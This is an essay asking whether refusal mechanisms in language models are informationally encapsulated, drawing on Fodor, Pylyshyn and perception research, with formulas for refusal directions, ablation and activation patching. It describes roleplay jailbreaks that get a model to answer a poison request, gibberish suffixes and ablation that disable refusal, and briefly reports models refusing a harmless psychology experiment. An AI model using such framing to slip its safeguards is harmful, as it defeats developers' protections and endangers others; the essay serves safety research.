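# Can safety mechanisms inside language models be informationally encapsulated?

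## What informational encapsulation is, in minds and in language models

A mechanism in a mind or a machine is informationally encapsulated if it uses only its own input and its own stored rules, regardless of the information and goals in the rest of the system. The philosopher Jerry Fodor introduced the term in 1983, mainly to describe human perception. The question of whether a mechanism is encapsulated now also arises for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but users can often get round the refusal by changing the text that surrounds the request.

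Suppose a user asks a model how to make a certain poison, and the model declines. The user then repeats the request word for word, but first tells the model that it is playing a toxicologist in a crime novel who is teaching an apprentice. This time the model answers. A prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse is called a jailbreak. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) studied jailbreaks like this one in three families of models. The added text (a persona, a scenario and instructions about how to reply) is ordinary language, and the prompt still openly states the harmful request.

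The effect can occur without an attacker. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports classic psychology experiments with language models as the subjects, including one on how people favour their own group when they divide rewards. Some models refused to take part. They refused far less often when the prompt gave them either of two personas, and their refusal rate also changed depending on whether the labels described fictional groups. The experiment tested only those two personas, so it is unclear whether any assigned role would also have reduced refusals.

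In the poison case, the wording of the request and the information in a correct answer are the same both times. An encapsulated refusal mechanism would have produced the same result twice. The model's behaviour differed, which shows that something outside the request influenced the process, though it does not show at what point.

### Fodor's modules

Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, argued that the mind contains modules, special-purpose mechanisms that handle perception and language. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, compared a module to a special-purpose computer with its own database, and set two conditions. First, the module's operations can access only that database and current stimulation. Second, some information available to other cognitive processes is unavailable to the module. Without the second condition, a creature that kept all its knowledge in one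 database would count as a module, even though it would have no other information to be sealed off from.

The standard example of informational encapsulation is the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines have the same length, but one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in reversed arrowheads, whose fins flare outwards. The line with reversed arrowheads looks longer, even to a viewer who has measured both lines, knows they are equal, and wants the illusion to stop. Fodor concluded that at least some of what a person believes and wants has no effect on at least some of the processes by which that person sees.

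An encapsulated process need not be simple. Fodor's other example was the blink reflex: people blink when a friend jabs a finger towards their eye, even if they know the friend would never hurt them. The reflex ignores what the person knows and involves no inference. Vision does involve inference, since the pattern of light on the retina fits many possible scenes and the visual system has to settle on one. Fodor argued that psychologists had shown perception to be a complicated inference and then wrongly assumed that it must draw on everything the perceiver knows. An inference needs premises, but they can come from a small private store of information. For the same reason, a very capable detector of harmful requests could in principle be encapsulated, and a crude one, such as a list of banned words that an instruction can switch off, could fail to be.

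Fodor gave nine marks of a module: domain specificity, mandatory operation, limited central accessibility, fast processing, informational encapsulation, "shallow" outputs, fixed neural architecture, characteristic patterns of breakdown, and a characteristic pace of development. A system does not need all nine to count as a module, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) describes encapsulation as more or less essential and says it explains several of the other marks.

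Whereas encapsulation restricts what information flows into a mechanism, limited central accessibility restricts what flows out, so the rest of the system receives the result but cannot inspect the intermediate steps. Someone who understands a spoken sentence is aware of its meaning but cannot access the analysis of sounds and syntax that produced it. A mechanism could have one property without the other. For example, a refusal mechanism might draw freely on a user's story even though the model could not report how the refusal came about.

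Mandatory operation, speed and shallow output go together. A mandatory mechanism starts when its stimulus arrives and runs to the end. For example, an English speaker cannot hear spoken English as noise. Fodor counted a process as fast if it takes half a second or less. The exact meaning of "shallow" is unsettled, but a shallow output takes little computation and is fairly general in content, like the categories "dog" and "chair" rather than "proton". Encapsulation helps to explain all three properties, because a mechanism that uses less information has less to compute and is unaffected by its owner's preferences. A bare label of "harmful" or "harmless" is shallow in this sense, unlike a judgement that a particular reply would help a particular person to defraud an employer.

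A mechanism is dissociable if it can break down while others keep working. Some brain injuries take away the ability to recognise faces but leave the rest of sight largely intact, which suggests that face recognition has parts of its own. Such specialisation does not imply encapsulation, since a part that does only one job may still draw on all of memory. The two are easy to confuse because some later writers, unlike Fodor, use "module" for any functionally specialised mechanism. If damage to one part of a language model stops it from refusing, that is evidence that the part is specialised, but it does not show whether the part is encapsulated.

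Fodor thought that only part of the mind was modular. He held that reasoning and forming beliefs cannot be encapsulated, because anything a person knows may be relevant to either.

### Beliefs, learning and degrees

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn defended a closely related claim in different terms in *Is Vision Continuous with Cognition?* (1999). He called a system cognitively penetrable if a person's goals and beliefs can alter the function it computes in a way that bears some logical relation to their content. Solving a crossword is penetrable because the solver's answers change to fit new facts. Early vision, the stage that works out the shapes of surfaces, is impenetrable on Pylyshyn's view. One part of a picture may change how another part looks, but this is compatible with his view because the influence stays within vision. Attention may make a detector more or less sensitive, but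 this is also compatible because the change has no logical connection with what the viewer believes. Pylyshyn avoided the word "module" because he thought it lumps several independent ideas together.

Encapsulation is a stronger property than impenetrability because it keeps out all information from elsewhere, not only beliefs, goals and similar states. An encapsulated system is therefore impenetrable, but an impenetrable system may be unencapsulated. Speech perception may be an example of the latter. When people hear the syllable "ba" while watching a mouth form "ga", many of them hear "da", which is known as the McGurk effect. Their hearing seems to draw on sight, although no belief has influenced it. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one can also treat speech perception as a single system that takes both sound and sight as inputs, and then it may be encapsulated.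 Whether a system counts as encapsulated thus depends on where one draws its boundary, and this problem is worse for language models.

Jailbreaks show the difference between the two properties. The crime novel changes the model's answer in a way that fits the story, because a toxicologist in a novel might well explain such things. Other jailbreaks attach a string of characters, often close to gibberish, found by computer search. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examines how such strings disrupt a signal inside the model on which refusal depends. A refusal mechanism that such strings can disrupt is not encapsulated, but this is hardly cognitive penetration in Pylyshyn's sense, because gibberish has no content to which the change could be a sensible response. Both failures matter for safety, and a broader notion of penetration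 covers them. The request is what the user asks for, and the context is everything else the model reads, including persona, story, argument, documents and its own earlier text. A safety mechanism is penetrated whenever the context changes its verdict on a fixed request.

McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion*, draw a second distinction, between synchronic penetration, which takes effect within seconds of a person's learning something, and diachronic penetration, which takes weeks or longer. Cases in between are hard to classify. McCauley and Henrich wrote that nobody had shown synchronic penetration of the Müller-Lyer illusion. Their evidence for diachronic penetration was a 1966 study of seventeen cultures, in some of which most people hardly experienced the illusion. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, have since challenged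 the idea that culture produces the illusion. Diachronic penetration is compatible with encapsulation. Jenkin (2025), in *Encapsulated Failures*, for instance, treats vision as substantially encapsulated from belief even though perceptual learning changes it over time.

This second distinction is easier to draw in language models than in people. Training changes the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds to text. During a conversation, the weights normally stay the same and only the text changes. Training's influence on how a model refuses is therefore diachronic, while the influence of a persona in the prompt is synchronic, even if the conversation lasts for days. Someone who retrains a model until it no longer refuses has changed the mechanism without testing its encapsulation. The central question is whether the surrounding text can change the mechanism's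 verdict while the weights stay fixed.

Fodor called a system modular only "to some interesting extent", and encapsulation in particular comes in degrees, so the answer need not be a plain yes or no. Jenkin lists several factors that determine the degree, including which information a system can access, how often and how quickly it does so, in how wide a range of situations, and which parts of the mind it can access at all. Edge detection in vision relies on contrast and rarely, if ever, uses information from the other senses. The language faculty regularly uses sight and hearing but not smell or taste, and belief formation uses every sense. Edge detection is therefore the most encapsulated of the three and belief formation the least, at least in terms of which parts of the mind they can access.

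The philosopher Peter Carruthers has proposed a much weaker notion, wide-scope encapsulation, on which a mechanism may use some outside information so long as it cannot use all of it. By Fodor's standard, such a mechanism is unencapsulated. The weaker notion is still useful, because a refusal mechanism might ignore every persona yet respond to a claim about the user's profession. A developer most needs to know which kinds of text affect that mechanism, and calling it "open" or "sealed" would leave that out.

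### How a transformer reads a request

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses 4,096 numbers per token and passes them through 32 layers of processing. Each layer makes two additions to the vector at every position in the text. In the notation of Arditi and colleagues, which leaves out some details, these are

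$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for the token at position $i$ as it enters layer $l$. The first addition comes from attention. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains, an attention layer consists of several heads, each of which combines information from the vectors at the current and earlier positions, weighting some more heavily than others, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. The second addition comes from a small network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. The vector is therefore a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. They call its values at a given layer and position the model's activations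 there.

The subscript $1{:}i$ stands for the causal mask, which lets each position use information only from itself and earlier positions. Only the last position has access to the entire text. The model turns the final vector at that position into a probability for each possible next token, adds a token to the text, and repeats. A refusal that opens with "I'm sorry" therefore begins with the model assigning a high probability to those words at the last position.

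The mask also determines what a story can affect. A persona placed before the request can influence the activations on the request's words. An instruction placed after the request cannot change those activations and can act only at later positions, where the model puts its reply together. In a chat model, these positions begin with fixed marker tokens, part of the chat template, which separate the user's message from the reply. Researchers often look for signs of a coming refusal at these tokens because they are the first to follow the whole message.

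A transformer that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore fine-tune it, training it further on examples or ratings of good replies, so that it follows instructions and declines harmful ones. Standard fine-tuning adjusts weights the model also uses for everything else it does, rather than adding a separate component for refusing.

### Directions and ablation

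To study refusal inside the network, researchers need some way of measuring it. A common method is to look for a direction in the space of activations along which a concept varies. Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations at a given layer and marker token, averaged each set, and subtracted:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}.$$

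Dividing $r$ by its length gives a vector of length one that points in the same direction. They computed a candidate vector this way for every layer and every marker token after the instruction, then kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of prompts.

In an invented example with two numbers per activation, two harmful prompts produce the activations (4, 6) and (6, 6), with mean (5, 6), and two harmless prompts produce (1, 3) and (3, 1), with mean (2, 2). The difference between the means is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt with the activation (4, 7) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8 along this direction. The harmful mean scores 7.8 and the harmless mean 2.8, so the new prompt looks harmful on this measure.

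Ablation means removing a component or a direction to see what depends on it. To ablate a direction, one subtracts from each activation the part that lies along it:

$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}.$$

In the example, this gives (4, 7) − 8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.8, 0.6), which scores zero along the direction and keeps the rest of the activation. Arditi and colleagues did this subtraction at every layer and every position so that the model could not restore the signal later. The opposite intervention adds $r$ to an activation. Adding (3, 4) to the harmless mean (2, 2) turns it into the harmful mean (5, 6), and if the direction governs refusal, the model should start to refuse harmless requests.

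The result depends on how the two sets of prompts differ. If the harmful prompts are about weapons and the harmless ones about cooking, the direction will partly reflect the topic. Chowdhury and colleagues reduced this problem by writing, for each harmful request, a harmless counterpart with the same subject, grammatical form and type of output. Refusal also involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared eleven sets of refusals and found that different kinds, such as declining for safety and declining for lack of ability, have distinct directions with a shared core. Finding a refusal direction also doesn't establish that the network has a self-contained refusal mechanism, because a direction is only a quantity measured in the residual stream, and many parts of the network may write to it.

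### What counts as outside

To apply Fodor's definition, we sort the information a mechanism uses into its input, its stored rules and outside information. For a module that parses English, Fodor took the sounds of an utterance as the input and a grammar of English as the stored rules, and he allowed the module no other information. In early vision, the input is the light reaching the eye, the stored rules are built-in assumptions about optics and geometry, and the viewer's memory of having measured the lines is outside information. For a refusal mechanism, the natural choice of input is the request, and the stored rules are whatever training has put into the weights about which requests to decline. The context around the request and the general knowledge in the rest of the network are outside information.

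In a transformer, however, these roles are not clearly separated. Vision has its own input channel, the eye, and a belief about a ruler does not arrive through it. A language model has only one input channel, so the request and the crime novel both arrive as tokens in the same sequence, often in the same message, and nothing in the architecture marks where one ends and the other begins.

In later layers, information from the request and the story mixes. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out formally that every component of a transformer reads from the residual stream, and that the stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. Suppose that a component in layer 15 produces the refusal. If its input is the vector it reads, it is trivially encapsulated, because that vector already includes anything the story contributed. The definition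 of encapsulation doesn't allow this for minds, because information that a system draws on while it works does not count as its input. If the input is instead only the words of the request, then nothing in the architecture protects a component that comes after the story from the story's influence. The component may still ignore the story in practice, because its weights may respond to some directions in the stream and not others. But that protection would come from training, and it might hold for the prompts that developers tried and fail on the next one. Fodor meant a firmer limit on access, one that the architecture imposes more or less permanently.

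The stored rules also raise a difficulty. Many developers give a model standing instructions in a system prompt, a block of text that precedes the conversation. An instruction there never to discuss poisons acts as a rule, but it reaches the network as text, just as a persona does. A mechanism that ignored all context would therefore miss the instruction.

Even the request can't always be separated from its surroundings. The meaning of "How much of it would be dangerous?" depends on an earlier sentence that establishes what "it" refers to. The request in the opening case is complete in itself, and for such requests a workable convention is to treat the words of the request as the input and all other text as outside it. Chowdhury and colleagues do this when they keep a request fixed and add or remove the persona, the scenario and the closing instructions around it. The convention lets an experiment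 detect penetration, but it doesn't determine whether the change was a mistake. If a hospital pharmacist explains why a dose matters and the model then rightly answers a question it had refused, that also counts as penetration.

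## How to tell whether context changes a mechanism or only its effects

When a model refuses a request made directly but answers it inside a story, the story may have changed any of several steps. For example, it may have stopped the model from detecting that the request is harmful, or left detection intact but weakened its link to refusal. Psychologists have argued over a similar question about sight since the 1940s. What people want and believe affects what they report seeing, but psychologists disagree about whether desires and beliefs affect vision itself or only what people then conclude, remember or say. The experimental controls from this dispute apply fairly well to language models.

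### The dispute over seeing

In 1947 Bruner and Goodman reported that children perceived coins as larger than cardboard discs of the same size, and that the effect was stronger in poor children than in wealthy ones. By Pylyshyn's account, their paper inspired about 300 experiments in the next decade. Interest declined after later researchers could reproduce the coin effect only when people judged size from memory, not while they were looking at the coins. Interest has since revived, and in *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016) Firestone and Scholl counted more than 175 papers published since 1995 that reported that some state outside perception alters what people see.

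Balcetis and Dunning had people throw a beanbag at a gift card on the ground, and the closest throw won the card. Throws at a $25 card fell short while throws at a worthless card did not, which they took as a sign that desirable things look closer. Witt, Proffitt and Epstein found that people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target judged the target to be farther away than people who had thrown a light ball did. Hansen and colleagues found that people judged a grey picture of a banana to be slightly yellow, apparently because they remembered what colour bananas are. If these researchers are right, vision draws on desire, effort and memory, so it is not encapsulated.

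Pylyshyn accepted that knowledge affects what people report, but argued that it acts only before or after early vision. It can direct attention to a place or feature beforehand, and it can affect the decision about what the object is afterwards. For example, a person may use anything they know about Ms Jones's habits and whereabouts to recognise her.

Signal detection theory can separate seeing from deciding by distinguishing sensitivity (how well someone can tell that a thing is present) from response bias (how ready they are to say so). Biederman and colleagues found that people were more sensitive to objects in scenes where they belonged, such as a toaster in a kitchen rather than a street. But they had pooled false alarms (reports of an object that isn't there) from both kinds of scene. As Pylyshyn recounts, Hollingworth and Henderson counted the false alarms separately and found that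 people demanded more evidence before reporting an out-of-place object. Once they allowed for this, the difference in sensitivity disappeared.

### Six pitfalls

Firestone and Scholl made a broader claim than Pylyshyn's, which covered only early vision. They argued that no study had yet given compelling evidence that beliefs, desires or similar states directly change what people see, and they traced the apparent evidence to six pitfalls.

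Researchers usually look for an effect where their theory predicts one and neglect cases where it predicts none. An eye defect that stretched El Greco's view of the world can't explain his elongated figures, as art historians once supposed, because it would have stretched his view of the canvas too, and the two distortions would have cancelled out. Firestone and Scholl applied this reasoning to a report that thinking about one's unethical actions makes a room look darker. Subjects in the original study rated the room's brightness with a number. Subjects in the new version chose from a set of grey patches, which should also have looked darker and cancelled the effect. They still chose a darker patch, so the change could not have been in how things looked.

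A second pitfall is to mistake judgement for perception. Woods and colleagues repeated the heavy-ball experiment with different instructions. Some people estimated how far away the target looked, and others estimated how far away they felt it was, taking non-visual factors into account. Only the second group showed the effect of effort.

People may also guess what an experiment is about and answer accordingly. People wearing a heavy backpack give higher estimates of a hill's slope, which some researchers took to mean that the hill looks steeper to them. When Durgin and colleagues told participants that the backpack held monitoring equipment, the effect disappeared.

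When an experiment compares different images, simple visual features may explain the result. Levin and Banaji found that a Black face looks darker than a White face even when the two photographs have the same average brightness. Firestone and Scholl blurred the photographs until most people thought both faces were the same race. Those people still judged the image made from the Black face to be darker. Shading alone can therefore make one face look darker, though race may also contribute.

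Attention is another possible explanation. A Necker cube is a line drawing that people can see in either of two orientations, seemingly at will. In experiments, the switch depended on which corner the viewer attended to, not directly on the decision to see the cube differently.

The last pitfall concerns memory. Gantman and Van Bavel flashed words on a screen and found that people identified morally relevant words more accurately than others. The moral words were also related to one another, like "crime" and "jail", so each could have made the next easier to retrieve from memory. Firestone and Scholl repeated the experiment with three sets of related words. The advantage was 8.6% for clothing, 4.3% for transport and 3.9% for morality, so morality had no special effect.

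All of these problems can also arise outside vision research. *Bottoms up! How top-down pitfalls ensnare speech perception researchers too* finds versions of them in speech research and argues that they can occur wherever researchers compare perceptual with cognitive processing.

### Whether attention counts

In a commentary published with the article, Balcetis and Cole defended the beanbag study against a follow-up by Durgin and colleagues. Durgin and colleagues told people to hit the target, not just land closest to it, and people threw farther. This suggests that the original short throws could have resulted from strategy. But the follow-up did not compare a valuable target with a worthless one, so Balcetis and Cole were right that it shows only a possible explanation. Firestone and Scholl replied that the follow-up had shown that differences in strategy alone produced similar effects.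 They also argued that people may have used different strategies for the valuable and worthless cards because they cared about winning only the valuable one. Lupyan (2017), in *Not even wrong*, granted that confounds affect some studies but rejected the conclusion that cognition has no effect on perception.

The hardest disagreement is over attention. Firestone and Scholl compared shifting attention to closing one's eyes, since both change the input to vision and have the same effect whatever the person's reason. Beck and Clevenger replied in a commentary that attention changes the processing too. When people search video clips for vehicles or humans, cells throughout much of the visual cortex become more responsive to whichever they are searching for. In the primary visual cortex, the same cells can carry information about different geometrical relations depending on the task. Firestone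 and Scholl answered that they had never claimed all attention is so simple, and that attention is part of perception in any case.

Others place the boundary inside vision. *Studies on cognitively driven attention suggest that late vision is cognitively penetrated* (2016) argues that attention lets cognition influence late vision but not early vision. Moore (1999), in *Cognitive impenetrability of early vision does not imply cognitive impenetrability of perception*, had objected to Pylyshyn that early vision is at best one component of perception, so protecting it from cognition would not protect the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the philosopher Green's compromise, in which cognition can penetrate perception only within strict limits and perception still counts as modular.

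These positions differ partly over the facts and partly over where the mechanism begins, and experiments can't settle the second question. Researchers should therefore say in advance which stage they are testing. A language model could have a recognition stage that ignores stories and a refusal stage that doesn't, in which case stories could still influence the model as a whole.

The word "attention" has a different meaning for transformers, where it names the operation that moves information between positions in the text. A story could reduce the weight that later positions give to the request, which is a little like looking away. But an attention head can also copy content from the story into the vectors for the request's own words, and looking away has no similar effect. For safety purposes, both count as penetration if they change the verdict on the request.

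### Controls for a language model

Suppose a model refuses fewer harmful requests when a user places them in a story. This has at least four possible explanations. The model may no longer recognise the harm. It may recognise the harm but not refuse. The prompt's length or format may have disrupted the model, regardless of the story's meaning. Or the story may have changed what the user is asking for.

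Separating recognition from refusal requires measuring each. Researchers can measure recognition by training a probe, a small classifier that reads a property such as harmfulness from the model's activations. Asking the model whether the request is harmful is less reliable because, as in the backpack problem, the story can influence the answer. For example, a model playing a toxicologist may answer as the toxicologist would.

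To control for length and format, the experimenter keeps the story's superficial features but removes its meaning, as with the blurred faces. This can be done by substituting a dull passage of the same length and layout, or by shuffling the story's words. If refusals fall just as far, the story's meaning was not needed to reduce them. Vocabulary requires a separate control, because words in a crime story such as "poison" and "corpse" may raise a harm score by association and hide a loss of recognition. A passage that uses those words without assigning the model a role would reveal this effect.

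The El Greco test has a counterpart too. An experimenter could place a request and several example requests inside the same story, then have the model rate how harmful the request is compared with the examples. If the story makes everything seem less harmful, the relative rating should stay the same, because the examples should seem less harmful as well. A lower relative rating would need another explanation. This works only if the story affects the examples as much as the request, so the examples should be similar to the request in subject and severity.

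One can check whether context has changed the request by comparing what a complete answer would contain with and without that context. A scene in which a toxicologist boasts about a poison doesn't need a working recipe, so that request differs from a request for the recipe. If the user wants the recipe in the toxicologist's voice, a complete answer would contain the same dangerous information as the plain recipe. In the earlier case of the hospital pharmacist, the information also stays the same, but its likely use changes.

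### A formal test

Let $s(r, c)$ be a mechanism's verdict on request $r$ in context $c$. The verdict could be a harm score from a probe or the probability that the model refuses. A probability is better than a single reply, because most chat models choose their words partly at random and can give different answers to identical prompts. The mechanism is encapsulated with respect to a set of contexts $C$ if, for every request being tested,

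$$s(r, c) = s(r, c') \quad \text{for all } c, c' \in C.$$

The choice of $C$ matters, since a mechanism may pass for one kind of context and fail for another.

The strict form of the condition is non-interference, a term from computer security meaning that changing one source of information cannot change a given output. Here, $C$ would contain everything the source could supply, such as every story a user could write. One story that changes the verdict disproves non-interference, but testing stories cannot prove it because nobody can try them all. A proof has to come from how the system is built, for example by showing that the story has no path to the mechanism.

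Where non-interference fails, a graded measure is more informative. For $n$ requests and two contexts, the average size of the change is

$$D(c, c') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\, s(r_i, c) - s(r_i, c') \,\big|.$$

The absolute value prevents changes in opposite directions from cancelling out. If a story makes a model refuse ten requests it used to answer and answer ten it used to refuse, the total number of refusals stays the same, although twenty verdicts have changed. The signed average still shows whether refusals rose or fell overall.

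A mechanism that refuses every request satisfies non-interference perfectly but is not a useful safeguard. Tests of encapsulation therefore need to be paired with tests of whether the mechanism can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an experimenter gives a model 100 harmful requests, first plain and then in each of three frames: a novel, a film script and a game. A probe scores each request and flags it as harmful if the score is above 5, and the experimenter counts the refusals.

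| Condition | Flagged as harmful | Refused | Refused when flagged | Refused when not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95 | 91 | 90 of 95 | 1 of 5 |
| Novel | 40 | 50 | 38 of 40 | 12 of 60 |
| Film script | 94 | 35 | 34 of 94 | 1 of 6 |
| Game | 60 | 30 | 27 of 60 | 3 of 40 |

When requests are framed as part of a novel, the probe flags far fewer of them, but the model still refuses about 95% of flagged requests and 20% of the rest, as it did without the frame. This suggests that the novel framing affects processing before or during recognition. When requests are framed as part of a film script, the probe flags almost as many as it did without the frame, but the model refuses only 36% of those flagged. The script framing therefore seems to weaken the link between recognition and refusal.

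The game does both. If $h$ is the share of requests flagged, $p$ the refusal rate among flagged requests and $q$ the rate among the others, the overall refusal rate is

$$R = hp + (1-h)q.$$

Changing only $h$ from its plain value to its value in the game would reduce refusals from 91 to about 65, and then changing $p$ and $q$ would reduce them to 30. In this order, weaker recognition accounts for 26 of the 61 lost refusals. But if $p$ and $q$ change first, refusals fall to about 43, which leaves only 13 for weaker recognition. The split depends on the order, so reporting only one figure would be misleading.

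Neutral text with the same length and format as the film script provides a baseline. If this text reduced refusals from 91 to 83, length and format could account for 8 of the 56 refusals lost with the script.

The novel condition needs a further check, for the reason Hollingworth and Henderson found with the toaster. Suppose the average harm score in the plain condition is 8 for harmful requests and 3 for harmless ones, and the novel lowers the harmful average to 4.5. If the harmless average falls to −0.5, the gap is still 5. The novel has shifted all the scores, and a lower threshold would separate the two kinds of request as well as before, provided the scores are no more spread out. If the harmless average stays at 3, the gap shrinks to 1.5, and most of the difference the probe measured is gone. Counting flags on harmful requests alone can't distinguish between these cases.

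Even with this check, the table contains only correlations. The 40 requests that the probe still flags in the novel may be the most blatant ones, which the model would refuse for other reasons. To find out whether recognition causes the refusals, researchers have to change the activations directly.

### What probing, ablation and swapping can establish

A successful probe shows that the activations at some layer and position contain information about harm, but not that the model uses it. The probe may rely on something that usually accompanies harm, such as the names of weapons, in which case its score would stay high in any story that kept those names. If the training examples were all plain requests, a low score inside a novel may instead reflect the probe's failure on unfamiliar text. Testing the probe on new harmful and harmless requests inside the fictional frame helps detect either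 problem.

If ablating a harm direction stops the model from refusing plain requests, then refusal depends on that direction under those conditions. This doesn't establish where the direction gets its information, so it can't by itself show encapsulation. If the model still refuses after the ablation, the direction may still contribute to refusal, because other components may compensate for its loss. If the model stops refusing, the result is hard to interpret when the ablation has pushed activations far outside their normal range and damaged the model generally. Researchers can check for such damage by testing the ablated model on unrelated tasks.

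Swapping activations between two runs, which researchers usually call activation patching, is the most direct way to find where a context has its effect. The experimenter runs the model on the plain request and saves the activations. They then run it on the framed request, replace the activations at a chosen layer and position with the saved ones, and see whether the refusal returns. It is also possible to swap only the part that lies along a harm direction $\hat r$ of length one:

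$$x'_{\text{framed}} = x_{\text{framed}} + \big(\hat r \cdot x_{\text{plain}} - \hat r \cdot x_{\text{framed}}\big)\,\hat r.$$

The swap gives the framed run the plain run's harm score and leaves everything else at that position unchanged. If the probability of refusal is 0.9 for the plain request and 0.3 for the framed one, and the swap raises the framed one's probability to 0.75, it has restored (0.75 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3), or 75%, of the loss. In the invented example, the swap should restore many refusals in the novel, where harm scores had fallen, but few in the film script, where they had hardly changed.

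The location of a swap affects what it can show. Replacing the whole vector at the last position after the last layer always restores the refusal at the first word of the reply, because that vector determines the word, so the result is no evidence about recognition. Swaps on the words of the request in earlier layers are more informative, since they test whether a preceding story changed how the model represented the request. The request should be worded identically in both runs, and neutral text of the same length as the story should precede the plain request, because the story moves the request to later positions in the text.

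The opposite swap, from the framed run into the plain one, tests whether the framed activations are enough to remove a refusal. The two swaps can give different results because a model may have several routes to refusal. Restoring one route may bring the refusal back, even if disrupting that route would not stop it. Both swaps give evidence only about the requests and contexts tested, so they can locate penetration, but failing to find any does not prove non-interference.

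## Whether safety functions have their own parts of the network

Researchers can disable small groups of neurons or weights in a language model and see which abilities fail. The results are good evidence that some functions, including some related to safety, have their own parts of the network. They are much weaker evidence that those parts are encapsulated, because disabling a part shows which abilities depend on it, not what information the part itself depends on.

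### Specialised reasoning

The broadest evidence of specialisation comes from ordinary abilities. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, each with 24 to 123 billion weights, on 46 tasks. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, which draw on different networks in the human brain.

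Each task consisted of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail that changes the right answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron in the MLPs, the researchers multiplied the difference in its activation between the two prompts by the sensitivity of the model's answer to that neuron. The product is large for neurons that both respond to the detail and affect the answer. They then compared the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. The overlap averaged 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains.

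To test whether these neurons matter, they replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with values from the altered prompts and tested the model on another task. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks shared a domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. The first figure is heavily influenced by formal reasoning, which supplied 20 of the 46 tasks and so about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs. For social reasoning, accuracy fell by only 7.9 points on tasks in the same domain and 2.0 points on tasks in other domains. Still, the loss was larger within a domain than across domains for all four domains and all six models. This pattern was mostly absent from GPT-2, an old model that did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks, so shared vocabulary within each domain probably doesn't explain it.

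These results don't show that the neurons for physical reasoning are unaffected by social information. A test of encapsulation must vary irrelevant context, but each pair of prompts differed only in the detail that decided the answer. The analysis also covered only MLP neurons and left out attention heads, which move information between positions in the text.

The small loss across domains is weaker evidence of separation than it looks. Answering whether an object floats doesn't require social reasoning, so disabling the social neurons should have little effect, even if the two systems exchange information whenever a question needs both. Every task arrives as text, and Han and colleagues suggest that language processing in early layers gives the reasoning systems a representation of the problem to work on. Yet ablating the top language neurons lowered performance in the other domains by less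 than half a point. Information can evidently pass between systems without this test detecting it. The researchers expect such exchange to be common. Predicting the end of a detective novel, for example, may require combining deduction, guesses about motive and the physics of a bullet's path.

### Inside and outside a shared workspace

Global workspace theory, a neuroscientific theory of consciousness, holds that the brain has many specialised processors that work largely in isolation, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that many of them can read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), researchers at Anthropic looked for something similar in the company's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

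For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers computed a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. Typically about 25 of these directions are active at each position, and together they account for less than 10% of the variation in activations. The researchers call this small part of the activations the J-space and argue that it works as a workspace.

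In one experiment, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked about the passage's language, the model identified it as French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. The model therefore also had information about the language outside the J-space, and only some tasks relied on the information inside it.

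Another experiment comes closer to testing encapsulation. Researchers told the model to imagine that the JavaScript code it was about to read was Python. The word "python" became much more active in the J-space. Outside the J-space, a probe for Python code stayed within about one standard deviation of its baseline, whereas real examples of the probed properties moved such probes by three to six standard deviations. The same pattern held for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters. This resembles the Müller-Lyer illusion, because telling the model to think of the input differently had little effect on a lower-level representation of it.

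The resemblance has limits. An instruction to imagine something is weaker than an assertion that it is true, and all four properties are plain from the text. The experiment did not cover harmfulness, which is often harder to judge from the text. The researchers also say they have no evidence that processing outside the J-space consists of encapsulated modules, and they note that a transformer has no obviously separable input processors.

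Information about safety enters the J-space. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, "unsafe" and "dangerous" became active while the model was still reading the message. When the model played a character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often became active at the start of its reply. Many components can read information in this form, since the MLP layers amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. If refusal draws on the J-space, it has access to facts about persona and scenario that an encapsulated mechanism would lack.

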